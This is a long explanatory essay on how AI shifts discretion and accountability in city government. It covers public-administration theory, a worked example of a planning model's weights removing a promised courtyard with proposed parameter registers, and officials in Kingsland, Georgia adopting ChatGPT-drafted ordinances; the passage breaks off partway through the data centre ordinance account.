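# AI, official discretion and accountability in city government

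## Discretion, accountability and the claim that AI separates them

City governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing range of work, including scoring benefit applications, drafting letters and by-laws, choosing which premises to inspect, and comparing designs for a building site. Public employees used to do this work themselves and made choices as they did it. When a city buys or builds a system to do the work, some of those choices pass to the people who design, configure and purchase the system. The rules about who answers for the result usually stay the same. Residents still complain to the same department, councillors question the same director, and courts review a decision issued in the city's name.

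Scholars of public administration describe this situation in terms of discretion and accountability, concepts they used long before cities had AI. They disagree about how far technology moves discretion away from officials and whether accountability suffers when it does.

### What the two words mean

The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that a public officer has discretion whenever the effective limits on the officer's power leave a free choice among courses of action or inaction. Inaction counts because a police officer who lets a speeding driver go with a warning has made a choice, as has one who writes a ticket. Because the definition refers to effective limits, a clerk who has full legal authority to reject a computer's proposal but lacks the time or information to do so has little discretion in Davis's sense, while a programmer with no legal authority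 may have a good deal.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky examined discretion among what he called street-level bureaucrats, the public employees who deal directly with residents' cases, such as welfare workers, inspectors and police officers. They work with vague or contradictory rules and never have enough time to examine every case fully, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that for residents, those routines are the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

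The old Dutch student-grant office is a good example of such work. According to *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), the officers knew many of their students, phoned to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a young woman less than a young man, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

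Bovens gives the most workable definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a council, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose consequences, as long as they are possible.

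This narrow definition leaves out things that people often call accountability. Publishing information does not qualify unless a particular forum examines it. Consultation does not qualify either, because in Bovens's account the actor answers after the fact, although he grants that officials who expect questions later will take more care beforehand. The actor can also be an organisation, so a city can be answerable for a decision that none of its employees can explain.

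In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2026), Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis who now teaches at Harvard, and the doctoral researcher Juncheng Yang trace the conflict between discretion and accountability to standardisation. Audits and performance reviews work best on uniform decisions, but officials who fit decisions to circumstances produce varied ones. Tight rules can also do harm. A mandatory-arrest policy, for example, makes police conduct predictable but requires arrests even where they are harmful. Writing for Data-Smart City Solutions, the Harvard programme he directs, Goldsmith complained that too much control produces "nonsensical rigidity" and stops traffic engineers and restaurant inspectors from solving ordinary problems. Discretion and accountability are still compatible in principle, because an official with wide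 discretion has the same duty to justify a decision as one with none, although the overseer's job is harder.

### How computers moved the choice

Bovens and Zouridis used the student-grant office to show how this balance changed once computers arrived. In the mid-1960s the machines only stored records and printed letters. But standard letters required standard categories of decision, which in turn required a standard assessment based on the same facts from every applicant. By the early 1980s the officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, though they remained formally responsible for assessing each application. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act spelled out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers. From then on a person considered an application only if the student objected.

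Speeding fines went through the same change more abruptly. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. After 1990, cameras photographed number plates and a central agency's computers sent out fixed penalties. Drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing might once have received a smaller fine, but the law no longer permitted this under the new system.

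Bovens and Zouridis called the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which nobody routinely handles individual cases. The designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turn a statute into software hold the discretion. They must decide what a vague term means, which definition to apply and which databases to connect. Their choices can be legally wrong. The designers of the student-grant system built one reading of the travel-expenses rules into the software, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

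The two authors saw many benefits in this. A computer is not influenced by seeing who has arrived by car, and they cited research in which the legal quality of decisions rose when expert systems supported them fully. The same research found that most errors occurred in cases the system supported only in part, because officials relied on it too heavily there. This was an early observation of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

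They worried about political control and asked, "Who checks the developers and their systems?" They proposed that parliament should review in advance how new rules are translated into software, that a body such as the national audit office should inspect the systems, and that citizens should be able to read the decision trees online. They also wanted hardship clauses for people whose circumstances fit none of the programmed categories. They limited the argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under if-then rules, and left open whether it would hold for teaching, nursing or policing.

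Eighteen years later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found that the shift had gone further. In 2014 the computer alone decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications. Civil servants handled the rest, which the system had flagged as possible fraud or which had an international element for which data were missing. In the child-benefit and income-tax systems, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the layers of old administrative software around them. Data analysts, a new profession, had wide freedom to decide which patterns marked a case as suspicious. At the traffic-fine agency, a small group of developers steered much of the software's development without any formal power to decide.

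Formal authority had not changed. A minister or senior manager still had to approve each new application or link between databases, and developers worked under that authority just as counter staff once had. This is the simplest form of the accountability gap, in which the people who answer for a decision no longer make the choices that determine it. Young, Bullock and Lecy argue in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* that AI is now speeding up the shift of discretion away from frontline officials.

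### What officials keep

Other researchers doubt that officials lost as much discretion as this history suggests. Frontline staff still handle exceptions and interpret the facts they enter into a form. Zouridis and colleagues themselves report that inspectors acted strategically to protect their freedom of judgement, and that officials in legally complex fields could adjust what they entered into a system to get the result they thought right. They also discuss a 2007 study of two Dutch cases by Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that computerisation had hidden frontline discretion without removing it. The system recorded the social worker's decision but not how much judgement it had required.

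Goldsmith and Yang review this debate and argue that AI's effect on discretion depends on the task. They say automation reduces discretion in routine, repetitive work, while better data and predictions can support it in complicated cases.

The evidence of concealed discretion counts against any claim that designers now make all the choices. It is less reassuring about accountability. If a caseworker manipulates the inputs to help a deserving family, the file shows an ordinary application that met the criteria, and a supervisor has no reason to ask about it. The same is true if a caseworker manipulates them to a family's disadvantage.

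### Goldsmith and Yang on redistribution

Goldsmith and Yang circulated their paper as a preprint in 2025, and the journal *Urban Governance* accepted a revised version in February 2026. The paper is conceptual, and they collected no new data but illustrated the argument with other people's case studies. They argue that AI redistributes discretion across levels of government, across professional roles, and between officials and citizens.

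Goldsmith told the Harvard Kennedy School in a 2026 interview, "So discretion doesn't disappear. It moves." He used inspections as an example. A supervisor who could once review only a small sample of cases can now compare a whole team and notice an inspector who keeps issuing warnings where colleagues issue fines. The inspector can see the premises' history when making a decision. Some authority moves to the supervisor and some to the people who design the system, while some stays with the inspector. Residents also gain a little authority when they can query city data in ordinary language.

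Three European cases carry most of the argument that human judgement survives:

- **Spain.** The regional government of Valencia uses a system named SALER to spot financial irregularities in public procurement. Civil servants treat its alerts as a starting point, can override them, and tell the IT staff which risk indicators need work. Some inspectors nevertheless found the model's logic hard to interpret and were unsure who was responsible.
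- **Denmark.** Caseworkers in job-placement services see a prediction of each client's risk of long-term unemployment. They discuss borderline cases together and remain free to reject the suggestion. They also noticed that the scores encouraged attention to "easier" clients, which works against those with the greatest need.
- **Sweden.** In Mölndal and Malmö, software checks applications for social assistance and suggests decisions. Caseworkers validate the output, take the final decision where a case needs professional judgement, and adjust the rules with IT staff when the software misclassifies people. Malmö used the time saved for more frequent meetings with clients.

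These cases suggest that officials can keep real influence when they are allowed to override a tool and help correct it, but they provide little evidence of how often cities meet those conditions. Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that part of the Swedish software is rule-based automation that cannot learn. They include such tools because agencies often run them alongside AI.

They then divide accountability into three kinds. Political accountability, in their usage, means that frontline staff answer to supervisors. AI strengthens it by recording decisions, as in a Brazilian environmental police force whose commanders can follow patrols in real time. But officers there reported that they began to favour what the dashboard measured, such as the number of patrols, over their own reading of a situation. Professional accountability is to colleagues and the standards of an occupation, and the main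 example is the Swedish caseworkers who helped to write the rules. Participatory accountability is to citizens. The examples are mostly chatbots, including a Norwegian municipal one whose logs staff study to find out where residents get stuck. This last kind only weakly meets Bovens's definition, because a chatbot gives residents information and the city feedback but does not by itself let anyone pass judgement on an official or impose a consequence.

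Goldsmith and Yang call their goal "accountable discretion", meaning flexible judgement combined with transparency and ethical control. They picture the old trade-off between discretion and accountability as a boundary on a graph, where more of one means less of the other, and suggest that AI can push the boundary outward so that a city gets more of both. For example, a tool that gives a health inspector the records needed to tell an honest first mistake from a pattern of unsafe conduct also logs who decided what, and when. The inspector can safely have more freedom because a supervisor can review those decisions.

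That argument is persuasive for front-line choices, which such a log captures, but weaker for choices made earlier. A record of which inspector clicked "warning" does not explain why a supplier gave one kind of violation twice the weight of another. Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge this difficulty, writing that a city which treats AI as a technical purchase risks handing value-laden decisions to algorithm designers beyond public scrutiny. They list fragmented responsibility among the dangers, and warn that discretion may move into "less visible spaces" and so reduce accountability. But their example of such a move comes from the front line, where legal professionals who disliked algorithmic oversight stalled and obscured data to protect their autonomy.

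Five principles follow from the analysis:

1. Give staff in every role the training and access to benefit from AI, so that power does not drift to the technically fluent and to central offices.
2. Revise civil-service rules and union agreements so that jobs can include duties such as checking a model.
3. Govern data well enough that others can audit what the system used.
4. Keep human judgement as the final authority, with a way for staff to question or override an output without penalty and to write down their reasons.
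5. Let residents influence how the city designs and monitors its systems, and report back on what their input changed.

Goldsmith and Yang argue that discretion and accountability can in many cases increase together, provided that institutions manage the risks. They offer a framework for cities to adapt and call for empirical research to test it, for instance using the approvals and overrides that permit and complaint systems already log.

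### The sharper claim

Deelstra (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The Urban Professional in the Age of AI*, a collection of essays for city planners. He cites Goldsmith and Yang's 2025 preprint for the view that AI "redistributes discretion without always redistributing accountability", and bases part of his rules for planning on it. In his source notes, he writes more cautiously that AI can redistribute discretion and therefore requires matching accountability arrangements. This is closer to what Goldsmith and Yang argue than the quoted wording, which is Deelstra's interpretation.

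The claim that AI separates discretion from accountability may still be true. The Dutch research supports it best, because it found that choices moved to developers and analysts while formal authority stayed with ministers and managers. Yet Zouridis and colleagues also noted that nobody had systematically examined whether democratic checks on IT developers had grown stronger in the meantime. The mechanism is clear, but finding out how often it leaves a real gap in accountability requires evidence from each case.

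### One benefit application, before and after a scoring tool

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her city for income support. Her bank statements show irregular deposits from a sister who helps with the rent.

Before the tool is introduced, a caseworker reads the statements, finds the deposits odd and asks about them. The caseworker believes the explanation, decides that a full investigation would waste everyone's time, and recommends granting the benefit. A supervisor signs. If the caseworker had refused, the woman could have objected, and the caseworker, who had weighed the deposits, could have been asked why they mattered.

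The city then buys a model that gives each application a risk score, here an estimate of the chance that it contains an error. The supplier's modellers train it on past investigations and include irregular deposits among the inputs. A manager decides to send the applications with the top tenth of scores to investigators. The woman's application is among them. She must produce six more documents and wait five weeks, and when the caseworker takes up her file, it is already labelled "high risk".

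| Step | Who chose before | Who answered before | Who chooses now | Who answers now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating irregular deposits as a warning sign | Caseworker, within department guidance | Caseworker, to the supervisor | Supplier's modellers, using the city's past cases | Department, to the council and courts; supplier, to the city under its contract |
| Sending the application for full investigation | Caseworker | Caseworker, to the supervisor | Manager who set the cut-off | Department; in practice the caseworker, when the woman asks |
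| Believing the explanation | Caseworker | Caseworker | Caseworker, who has seen the score | Caseworker |
| Granting or refusing the benefit | Caseworker and supervisor | Both, inside the department; the city, in court | Caseworker and supervisor | Both, inside the department; the city, in court |

The last row is the same before and after, so anyone who looked only at the final decision would conclude that the officials were still in charge. The first two rows change, although nobody has broken a rule and the city remains answerable throughout. If the woman complains about the delay, the caseworker can explain how they read her documents but does not know why her file was chosen. The manager could explain the cut-off, if anyone remembers that a manager set it. The modellers could explain the deposits, but they have no duty to her or to the council, and the city can demand an explanation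 only if its contract provides for one.

Reformers have proposed three remedies for such a gap. Named sign-off requires an identified person to approve a particular output or decision and answer for it, which here might mean the manager who set the cut-off as well as the caseworker. A decision record stores evidence of how people reached a decision, including drafts, inputs, settings, overrides and reasons, so that someone could later find out why the deposits counted against her. Pre-decision visibility means showing the assumptions and choices to those entitled to challenge them before the decision is fixed, so that councillors or a claimants' group could object to the use of irregular deposits before the model processed the first application.

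## A planning model that removes a promised courtyard

Urban planners spend much of their time comparing options before a council or project board chooses one. The comparison is difficult because the parts of a site affect one another. Adding a floor of flats, for example, changes the land price, the demand for parking and the shadow on the schoolyard next door. So planning teams have usually worked out about three options in detail and left the rest unexamined.

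Optimisation software lets planners examine far more options. An early example is Delve, a tool from Sidewalk Labs, which belonged to the same corporate group as Google. According to RIBA Journal, the project team entered facts about the site, such as floor area and height limits, and the outcomes it cared about most, such as cost or daylight. The software then found the best-performing options and ranked them by those priorities. Planners also use AI to sort consultation responses and to query digital twins, which are up-to-date computer models of real districts that planners use to test changes.

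Research on these tools has grown faster than their use. Deelstra, who works on housing and urban development strategy for the Dutch city of Leeuwarden, cites a 2025 count by Si, Yao and Wu showing that researchers published 3.6 times as many papers on AI in urban planning in about two years as in the previous 39. He thinks planning offices lag well behind, and blames procurement rules, IT security policies, scattered data and the lack of an agreed routine for checking the software's output.

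### Deelstra's case

Deelstra illustrates his argument with an invented case. A housing strategist working on the redevelopment of a station area opens a revised table of what the project would build. The plan meets its density targets, the finances balance, and the risks are rated amber instead of red. But the amount of underground parking has changed while the assumed land value has not. To protect the developer's margin, the optimisation model has cut the reserve for long-term infrastructure and shrunk a public courtyard that the city promised to a neighbourhood group in 2024. She almost misses the problem, but her AI assistant finds it by comparing the draft agreement with the project's list of commitments.

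The city had written the promise down, but nobody had entered it in the model as binding. The model therefore treated the courtyard's size as adjustable, like that of a parking level. Its instructions favoured density and land receipts, and a smaller courtyard helped with both.

Deelstra does not say who set up the model, but the steps are easy to imagine. One official logs the promise correctly. An analyst enters open space as adjustable, which is reasonable at an early stage of most projects. A manager asks for more homes and a better land result because the council has asked for both. The strategist then receives a plan that meets every criterion in the model. All of them have followed the rules, and none has decided to break a promise. But if the plan had gone through, the project director and the council would have had to explain the smaller courtyard to the neighbourhood.

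In the story, the strategist rejects the plan, tells the system to protect the courtyard and runs it again. She can do this because she was in the room when the city promised the courtyard. Deelstra then asks what would have happened if nobody involved had been there, a supplier had configured the model, the setting had come from a previous project, and officials had approved the result in a meeting that ran over. The city would still be answerable, but nobody inside it could find out who had made the choice. In *Three paradigms, one professional*, an earlier version of one of the book's chapters, he adds that a city relying on a supplier's model partly lets a company with different interests and limited accountability define "optimal".

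A planner could make the same mistake with a spreadsheet, and planners weighted and scored options long before they had AI. But a designer who drew three options by hand would have had to draw the smaller courtyard, and might have asked about it. When software compares hundreds of combinations, people look only at the few that rank highest, so the settings affect which options anyone inspects as well as which one wins.

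### How a weight decides the matter

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. For simplicity, the second option builds over the whole courtyard. The model scores each option from 0 to 1 on land revenue and on public space, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results. The two weights sum to 1.

| Option | Revenue score | Public space score | Total with revenue weighted 0.50 | Total at 0.60 | Total at 0.65 |
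|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the courtyard | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Builds over it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

If *w* is the weight on revenue, the option with the courtyard scores 0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*), which simplifies to 0.9 − 0.4*w*. The option without it scores 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*), or 0.3 + 0.6*w*. The two scores are equal when *w* is 0.60, and the model removes the courtyard at any higher weight.

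Whoever raises the revenue weight from 0.55 to 0.65 therefore decides what happens to the courtyard, possibly without knowing it. In a meeting, the change would sound like a modest statement that money is tight. Deelstra calls a set of weights "a political document in numerical form", which seems right in this example.

A planner has to measure public space somehow, perhaps by its area, but Deelstra points out that area does not show whether teenage girls, older residents or children without gardens can use the space. He wants officials to record, for every public value in a model, both the measure they use and why it falls short. He also cites a study by Moghaddam and Cao of 28 urban AI systems, including a system for detecting gunshots by sound that was 97% accurate on its own metric but only 9.1% effective at its policy objective. A planning model can also do well on its own measure and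 fail at the purpose behind it, though Deelstra admits that gunshot detection has little in common with housing.

### Making the promise a constraint

The city could instead enter the promise as a hard constraint, a condition that every option must meet before the software scores it. The software would then exclude the second option whatever the weights, even with revenue weighted at 0.90, where that option would otherwise win by 0.84 to 0.54. Giving public space a higher weight would protect the courtyard less, because a large enough gain in revenue could still outweigh its loss.

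Once the courtyard is a constraint, the ranking no longer shows what the city gives up to keep it. If councillors want to know how many more affordable homes could be built without the courtyard, the team has to run the model both with and without the constraint. In Deelstra's story, the new options are more expensive and harder to explain. One needs a political decision about the city's capital budget, and another needs a new agreement with the developer on phasing. A third requires the council to say whether the housing target or the courtyard matters more now that the finances have changed.

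Constraints can also conflict. A city may promise both a courtyard of a certain size and more homes than will fit around it. If it enters both promises as fixed, no plan can satisfy both, and someone with the authority to break one must do so openly. Deelstra accepts that cities sometimes have to revise promises, and objects only to a model doing so before anyone with that authority has considered the matter.

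### The three rules

Deelstra turns the lesson into what he calls a doctrine of use, a planning institution's own written rules for AI. It has three main rules.

First, before the model runs, planners would write down which commitments it may not trade away and give it those commitments as constraints. Deelstra's sample instruction requires variants with 450 to 650 homes, at least 35% of them affordable, with no loss of the promised courtyard and a cap on public investment. The system must also test construction cost increases of 5, 10 and 15 percent, flag any option that relies on unapproved assumptions, and show the constraints and assumptions before ranking anything.

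This rule only works if planners know what the city has promised. Deelstra therefore proposes a commitment register, which lists each promise with its status, the person responsible for it and the date for follow-up. A developer's contract will certainly be on file, but an alderman's remark at a residents' meeting may not be. Deelstra wants the project's records to cover verbal and implied commitments as well as formal ones, and warns that a city which takes formal documents more seriously will favour institutions over residents. Somebody still has to decide whether a remark like the alderman's counts as a promise, which is hard and leaves that person considerable discretion.

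Under the second rule, the institution names a project leader to sign for each consequential judgement before an output reaches a decision-maker, so that nobody can attribute the judgement to "the AI workflow". This is stricter than a signature at the end of a report. In the courtyard case, one person would sign for treating the courtyard as adjustable, and perhaps the same person would sign for the recommendation. With only the second signature, the signatory would answer for a setting they might never have seen.

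Much depends on the definition of "consequential", which Deelstra leaves to each institution. The signatory also has to resist automation bias. Deelstra cites an audit by Poudel and colleagues (2026) of six commercial language models answering questions about urban infrastructure. It found that 51.3% of the sources the models cited were fabricated or impossible to verify, and that higher stated confidence was weakly correlated with worse reasoning. A project leader therefore cannot judge such an output by its stated confidence.

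The third rule is that the institution says how it will use staff time before AI frees it up. If summarising a consultation takes three days instead of three weeks, Deelstra wants planners to spend the time saved on minority views that the summary flagged but did not resolve. He also wants junior planners to analyse part of the material by hand before they see the AI's version, so that they learn to recognise a bad answer. Producing options faster gives a team more to check and defend, and a team that uses the spare time to generate still more options will be worse off.

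This rule looks the easiest of the three to abandon. A finance director can turn more than two weeks of saved work into a budget cut, while the benefit of better checking is hard to show. Deelstra himself says a municipality under budget pressure has no short-term incentive to pay for training junior staff.

### What goes in the parameter register

The first two rules require a record of the model's settings. Deelstra calls this an open parameter register and wants it to contain every weight, threshold and objective function, meaning the formula the software is set to maximise. At present such settings may sit in the software's prompt history, where a councillor would not find them. Deelstra would not accept an entry that reads only "public space quality: 0.35". The table lists the fields he asks for, with invented entries for the station area.

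| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Weight | Land revenue 0.65; public space 0.35 |
| Source | Proposal from the finance department after a fall in expected sales prices |
| Approving authority | Project board |
| Relevant policy or commitment | Council housing target; courtyard promised to the neighbourhood group in 2024 |
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Review trigger | New sales figures, or any option that reduces the courtyard |
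| Authority to change | City council |
| Public accessibility | Published in full on the project website |

The fourth field is probably the most useful. Whoever fills it in has to look for promises that the weight might affect, and a reader can see that the board knew about the courtyard when it approved a weight of 0.65.

However, the list's fields describe only weights, and in Deelstra's story the damage came from an earlier setting that made the courtyard adjustable. He says such a choice must be open to audit, so a city using his list should add a field showing whether each item is fixed or adjustable, and who decided that.

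In the first edition of the book, Deelstra asked for three things: who approved the weight, which promise or policy it reflects, and when a changed weight must return to the council. The second edition is more complete but gives elected members less control, because it replaces the return to the council with a general "review trigger" and "authority to change". A city could satisfy those with a note that the project analyst will look again in June.

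According to both editions, the public authority should own the register because it has to defend the choices. The supplier and the project's analyst have supporting roles. A city that buys its model would therefore need a contract that requires the supplier to disclose the settings.

### The right to challenge

Publishing the settings achieves little if nobody can do anything about them. Deelstra's test is whether someone outside the project can challenge them in time. That means before the council adopts the programme, before the project board selects a preferred option, or before the parties to a contract fix the main design choices. He wants each institution to specify:

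- who can pause an optimisation
- who can demand that a commitment count as fixed
- who can contest a weight
- who can require an alternative scenario
- where officials record the challenge.

He insists that the procedure should include these powers so that they do not depend on a brave project manager or an unusually well-organised residents' group.

In the station area, the neighbourhood group might read the register, notice the revenue weight of 0.65 and ask for a run at 0.50, which would show that the courtyard stays at the lower weight. The project board could still choose the other option, but it could no longer say that the model had left it no choice. Deelstra argues that planners often fail to distinguish between three answers: that something is not possible, that they did not choose it, and that nobody has funded it. The courtyard is possible, so the board would have to say that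 it preferred the revenue.

The timing matters because consultation often starts too late. Residents may get to move trees and discuss roof gardens on a screen after officials have settled the housing mix and finances. Deelstra imagines a resident at such a meeting asking, "Which of these things can still actually change?"

His proposal does not settle who rules on a challenge, how quickly they must answer, or what happens if the board ignores it. Without those answers, the right could be little more than another consultation. Deelstra concedes that it would also slow projects down. The people who would have lived in the extra homes are unlikely to be at the meeting to argue for them.

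Deelstra goes too far when he says that his rules close the accountability gap by making accountability visible before a decision instead of auditable afterwards, because accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact. If the board builds over the courtyard despite the group's challenge, the group will need the register and the record of its challenge when it complains to the council. A city therefore needs to keep such records as well as make accountability visible before a decision.

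### Objections to the rules

Deelstra himself raises several objections, including that a register can become "compliance theatre", a document that nobody reads, contests or revises. He proposes tying it to a formal meeting where authorised decision-makers examine the weights and can amend them. This would help, although councillors could easily approve a long technical appendix without discussing it.

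A more awkward objection is that officials may keep records mainly to defend themselves. A city with a dated, approved entry for the 0.65 weight can justify losing the courtyard more easily than a city with no entry, even if the reasoning was poor. Staff will also write less candidly if they expect someone to use their notes against them. Deelstra looks to aviation and medicine for help. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs a programme that encourages airline employees to report safety problems voluntarily through enforcement-related incentives. Doctors distinguish the clinical record from their working notes. He admits that neither comparison fits planning very well.

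A city could publish who approved each setting and keep officials' working notes about their doubts confidential, at least for a time. But residents may need to see those doubts. If an analyst wrote that the model should have treated the courtyard as fixed and a manager disagreed, the approved entry would show only the manager's view. No arrangement can fully inform residents and fully protect the notes, but the case for disclosure is stronger when a decision takes away something the city promised.

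Deelstra also considers the criticism that showing trade-offs can make planning less political. Once the neighbourhood group is arguing for 0.50 instead of 0.65, it has accepted that the courtyard is something to weigh against money. Whoever built the model still controls what goes into it. Deelstra replies that some values need to be named as values, without first having to be justified by a measurable benefit such as less heat or more social contact. A hard constraint partly allows this, because it lets a city keep a promise without giving the courtyard a score.

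### Which weights should go to the council

A council cannot vote on every weight in a feasibility model, which contains assumptions about construction costs, rents, interest rates, parking, phasing and much else, and changes with the market. Deelstra does not ask councillors to approve all of this. He is happy for software to check a site against fixed height limits, for instance, but says councillors should make choices such as whether to trade public space for density.

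The two kinds of choice are hard to separate. Deelstra suggests starting with the ten assumptions that matter most and recording where each came from, who is responsible for it, its date and when to review it. He also wants to move sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the result changes when an input changes, from the technical appendix to the centre of the decision paper.

A city can use this to decide who should make the choice. Suppose everyone involved would accept a revenue weight between 0.40 and 0.55. The courtyard wins throughout that range, so officials can pick the weight. If the acceptable range is instead 0.55 to 0.65, it includes the tie at 0.60, so the weight chosen could change the outcome and the council should decide. The council should also decide whenever an option would break a recorded promise, no matter how large that option's lead is.

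The filter can miss the combined effect of changes when analysts test one input at a time. With revenue weighted at 0.55, the courtyard wins by 0.68 to 0.63. Raising the weight to 0.58 leaves it ahead, by 0.668 to 0.648. If the weight stays at 0.55 but a designer adds a roof terrace to the other option, raising its public space score from 0.3 to 0.4, the courtyard still wins, by 0.68 to 0.675. With both changes, it loses by 0.668 to 0.690. Two officials could each make one of these changes, test it alone and correctly report that it did not affect the result.

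Analysts therefore need to vary the main inputs together, and someone has to choose the ranges they test. At the start of a project, a council could approve those ranges and the conditions under which a decision must return to the council, then let officials choose the individual numbers. This would take far less of the council's time than voting on each weight, and councillors would know in advance which changes they were entitled to see.

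### How close current practice comes

The closest real example Deelstra describes is from the Dutch city of Amersfoort. Between 2021 and 2025, the city worked with the national public health institute RIVM, the province of Utrecht and others to connect health calculations to three-dimensional planning models. They tested the method in three parts of the city. Planners could see how a design would affect greenery, air quality and heat stress before the decision was final. The province has since developed a version that other places can use.

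This lets councillors see the consequences of a design before they decide. Deelstra's register would also show the weights used to rank the designs. Without it, councillors might know that one design makes a street hotter in summer but not how much heat counted in the ranking. A related problem is dependence on one supplier's closed system, which the European Commission's Local Digital Twin Toolbox could reduce by offering cities modular tools built on common standards.

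The American Planning Association, which has about 40,000 members, covered AI in its 2026 trend report. Deelstra reads the report as evidence that planners have moved from asking whether a tool works to asking under what rules and for what public purpose a city should use it. Petra Hurtado, the association's foresight chief, said in the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *From AI to the Future of Work* that planners would have to learn how the tools work and how to use them ethically and responsibly.

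*Inspiratiedocument Data, Digitalisering en AI* (2026), from the Dutch Community of Practice Grootschalige Woningbouwgebieden, collected publications and cases on using AI to speed up and improve large housing developments. *Projectenoverzicht* (2026), City Deal Over AI's list of Dutch urban AI projects, listed "Transparency cards" as still in development in August. Such work may lead to firmer rules, but neither document requires a planning office to disclose any of the weights in its model.

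Deelstra presents his full set of rules as a proposal and argues for it using an invented case and research from neighbouring fields such as public administration and software engineering. He says that such evidence can identify a mechanism but cannot prove what will happen in planning. Similarly, the calculation above shows that a weight can decide whether a courtyard is kept, but not how often this happens in real projects or whether a register would prevent it.

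## City officials drafting laws and letters with ChatGPT

A chatbot can write the whole text that a council votes on, whereas a planning model adjusts the numbers in a proposal. In 2023, councillors in Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had written it. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed this after the vote and said he had not changed a word, according to *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023).

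Rosário disclosed his use of ChatGPT because he wanted to start a debate. Few other officials have volunteered such information, so the best evidence comes from chat logs that journalists obtained through public-records laws. One large set is from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, and another is from Everett and Bellingham in Washington state.

### The Kingsland transcripts

In autumn 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 US local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that officials had used in writing laws. Some refused, citing legal privilege, a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions, and many were still searching when he published. Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager, sent his entire ChatGPT history. Hsieh described its 1,974 sessions in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). They ran from November 2023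 to September 2026, all on a free account.

As Kingsland's city manager since 2014, Spell runs the city's daily business for its elected council. He often takes on work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. At first he mostly asked ChatGPT to revise emails, but by spring 2025 he was using it several times almost every working day, and for more important work. That work included rules on exceptions to the zoning code, employee benefits and the city manager's own powers, according to *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l’IA ?*, a French summary of Hsieh's investigation (Guillaud, 2026).

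In April 2024, ChatGPT took about 15 seconds to write a policy on the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, a federal employment law. Spell also asked it for a policy under Title VI, the federal ban on discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his prompt, a single instruction to write one for the city. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), the policy passed four days later with only the contact details changed.

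In October 2025, Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance on backflow, the reverse flow of water through pipes. ChatGPT wrote a first draft and offered to turn it into a fully formatted ordinance with definitions and a transition plan. Spell answered "yes" 40 seconds later. ChatGPT then offered a resolution setting fees and inspection dates, and a guide for staff and water customers, and he accepted those too. The session lasted about three minutes. Two weeks later the city approved the package almost word for word.

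The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that the $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the superintendent did not recognise another of the fees. A fee resolution needs an amount and an interval, and when Spell gave no details, ChatGPT filled them in. Hsieh argues that ChatGPT was in effect making policy decisions that nobody can now explain.

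ChatGPT's offers to do more also affected what the city adopted. From April 2025, more than half of its replies to Spell ended by suggesting a next step. He did not always accept, but an official who starts out writing one ordinance can easily end up with a fee schedule and a staff manual as well.

The tiny-house rules that Spell requested in March 2025 had a similar problem. His prompt gave only aims, such as limiting the effect on existing neighbourhoods and keeping the new ones attractive, and left the standards to ChatGPT. Hsieh showed the text to a planning official from another county, who found many provisions vague. One required a distance of about 150 metres but didn't specify whether to measure to the nearest house or the property line. On a large plot, that could determine whether anyone may build. When Hsieh asked Spell what certain terms in another resolution referred to, he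 said he would have to ask GPT.

Spell says that he and his staff review every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as it is when it needs no editing. He has a point, because the three-minute session shows only how long the drafting took, and staff had two weeks to read the backflow package before the city approved it. A text may also go unedited because it is good. But the superintendent, who knew the most about water charges, disagreed with one and did not know where another came from, which is hard to reconcile with a thorough review. Automation bias may have played a part, although chat logs are not enough to establish that.

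### The data centre ordinance, from prompt to repeal

In late 2025, Spell heard talk of a possible data centre in Kingsland, which had no standards for such buildings. He found rules that DeKalb County, near Atlanta, was considering. On 23 December he pasted them into ChatGPT and asked it to rewrite them for his city. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and he accepted its suggested additions within minutes.

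Spell had decided that the city needed an ordinance and that DeKalb's was a suitable model. ChatGPT wrote or edited most of the rest, including the preamble, the standards for water and noise, and the rules for testing generators.

Spell formally submitted the ordinance, and the council passed it 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member admitted not knowing who had put it together but called it "really good work". Nobody had told the council that ChatGPT was involved, according to the AI Governance Institute, and Kingsland had no policy on using AI.

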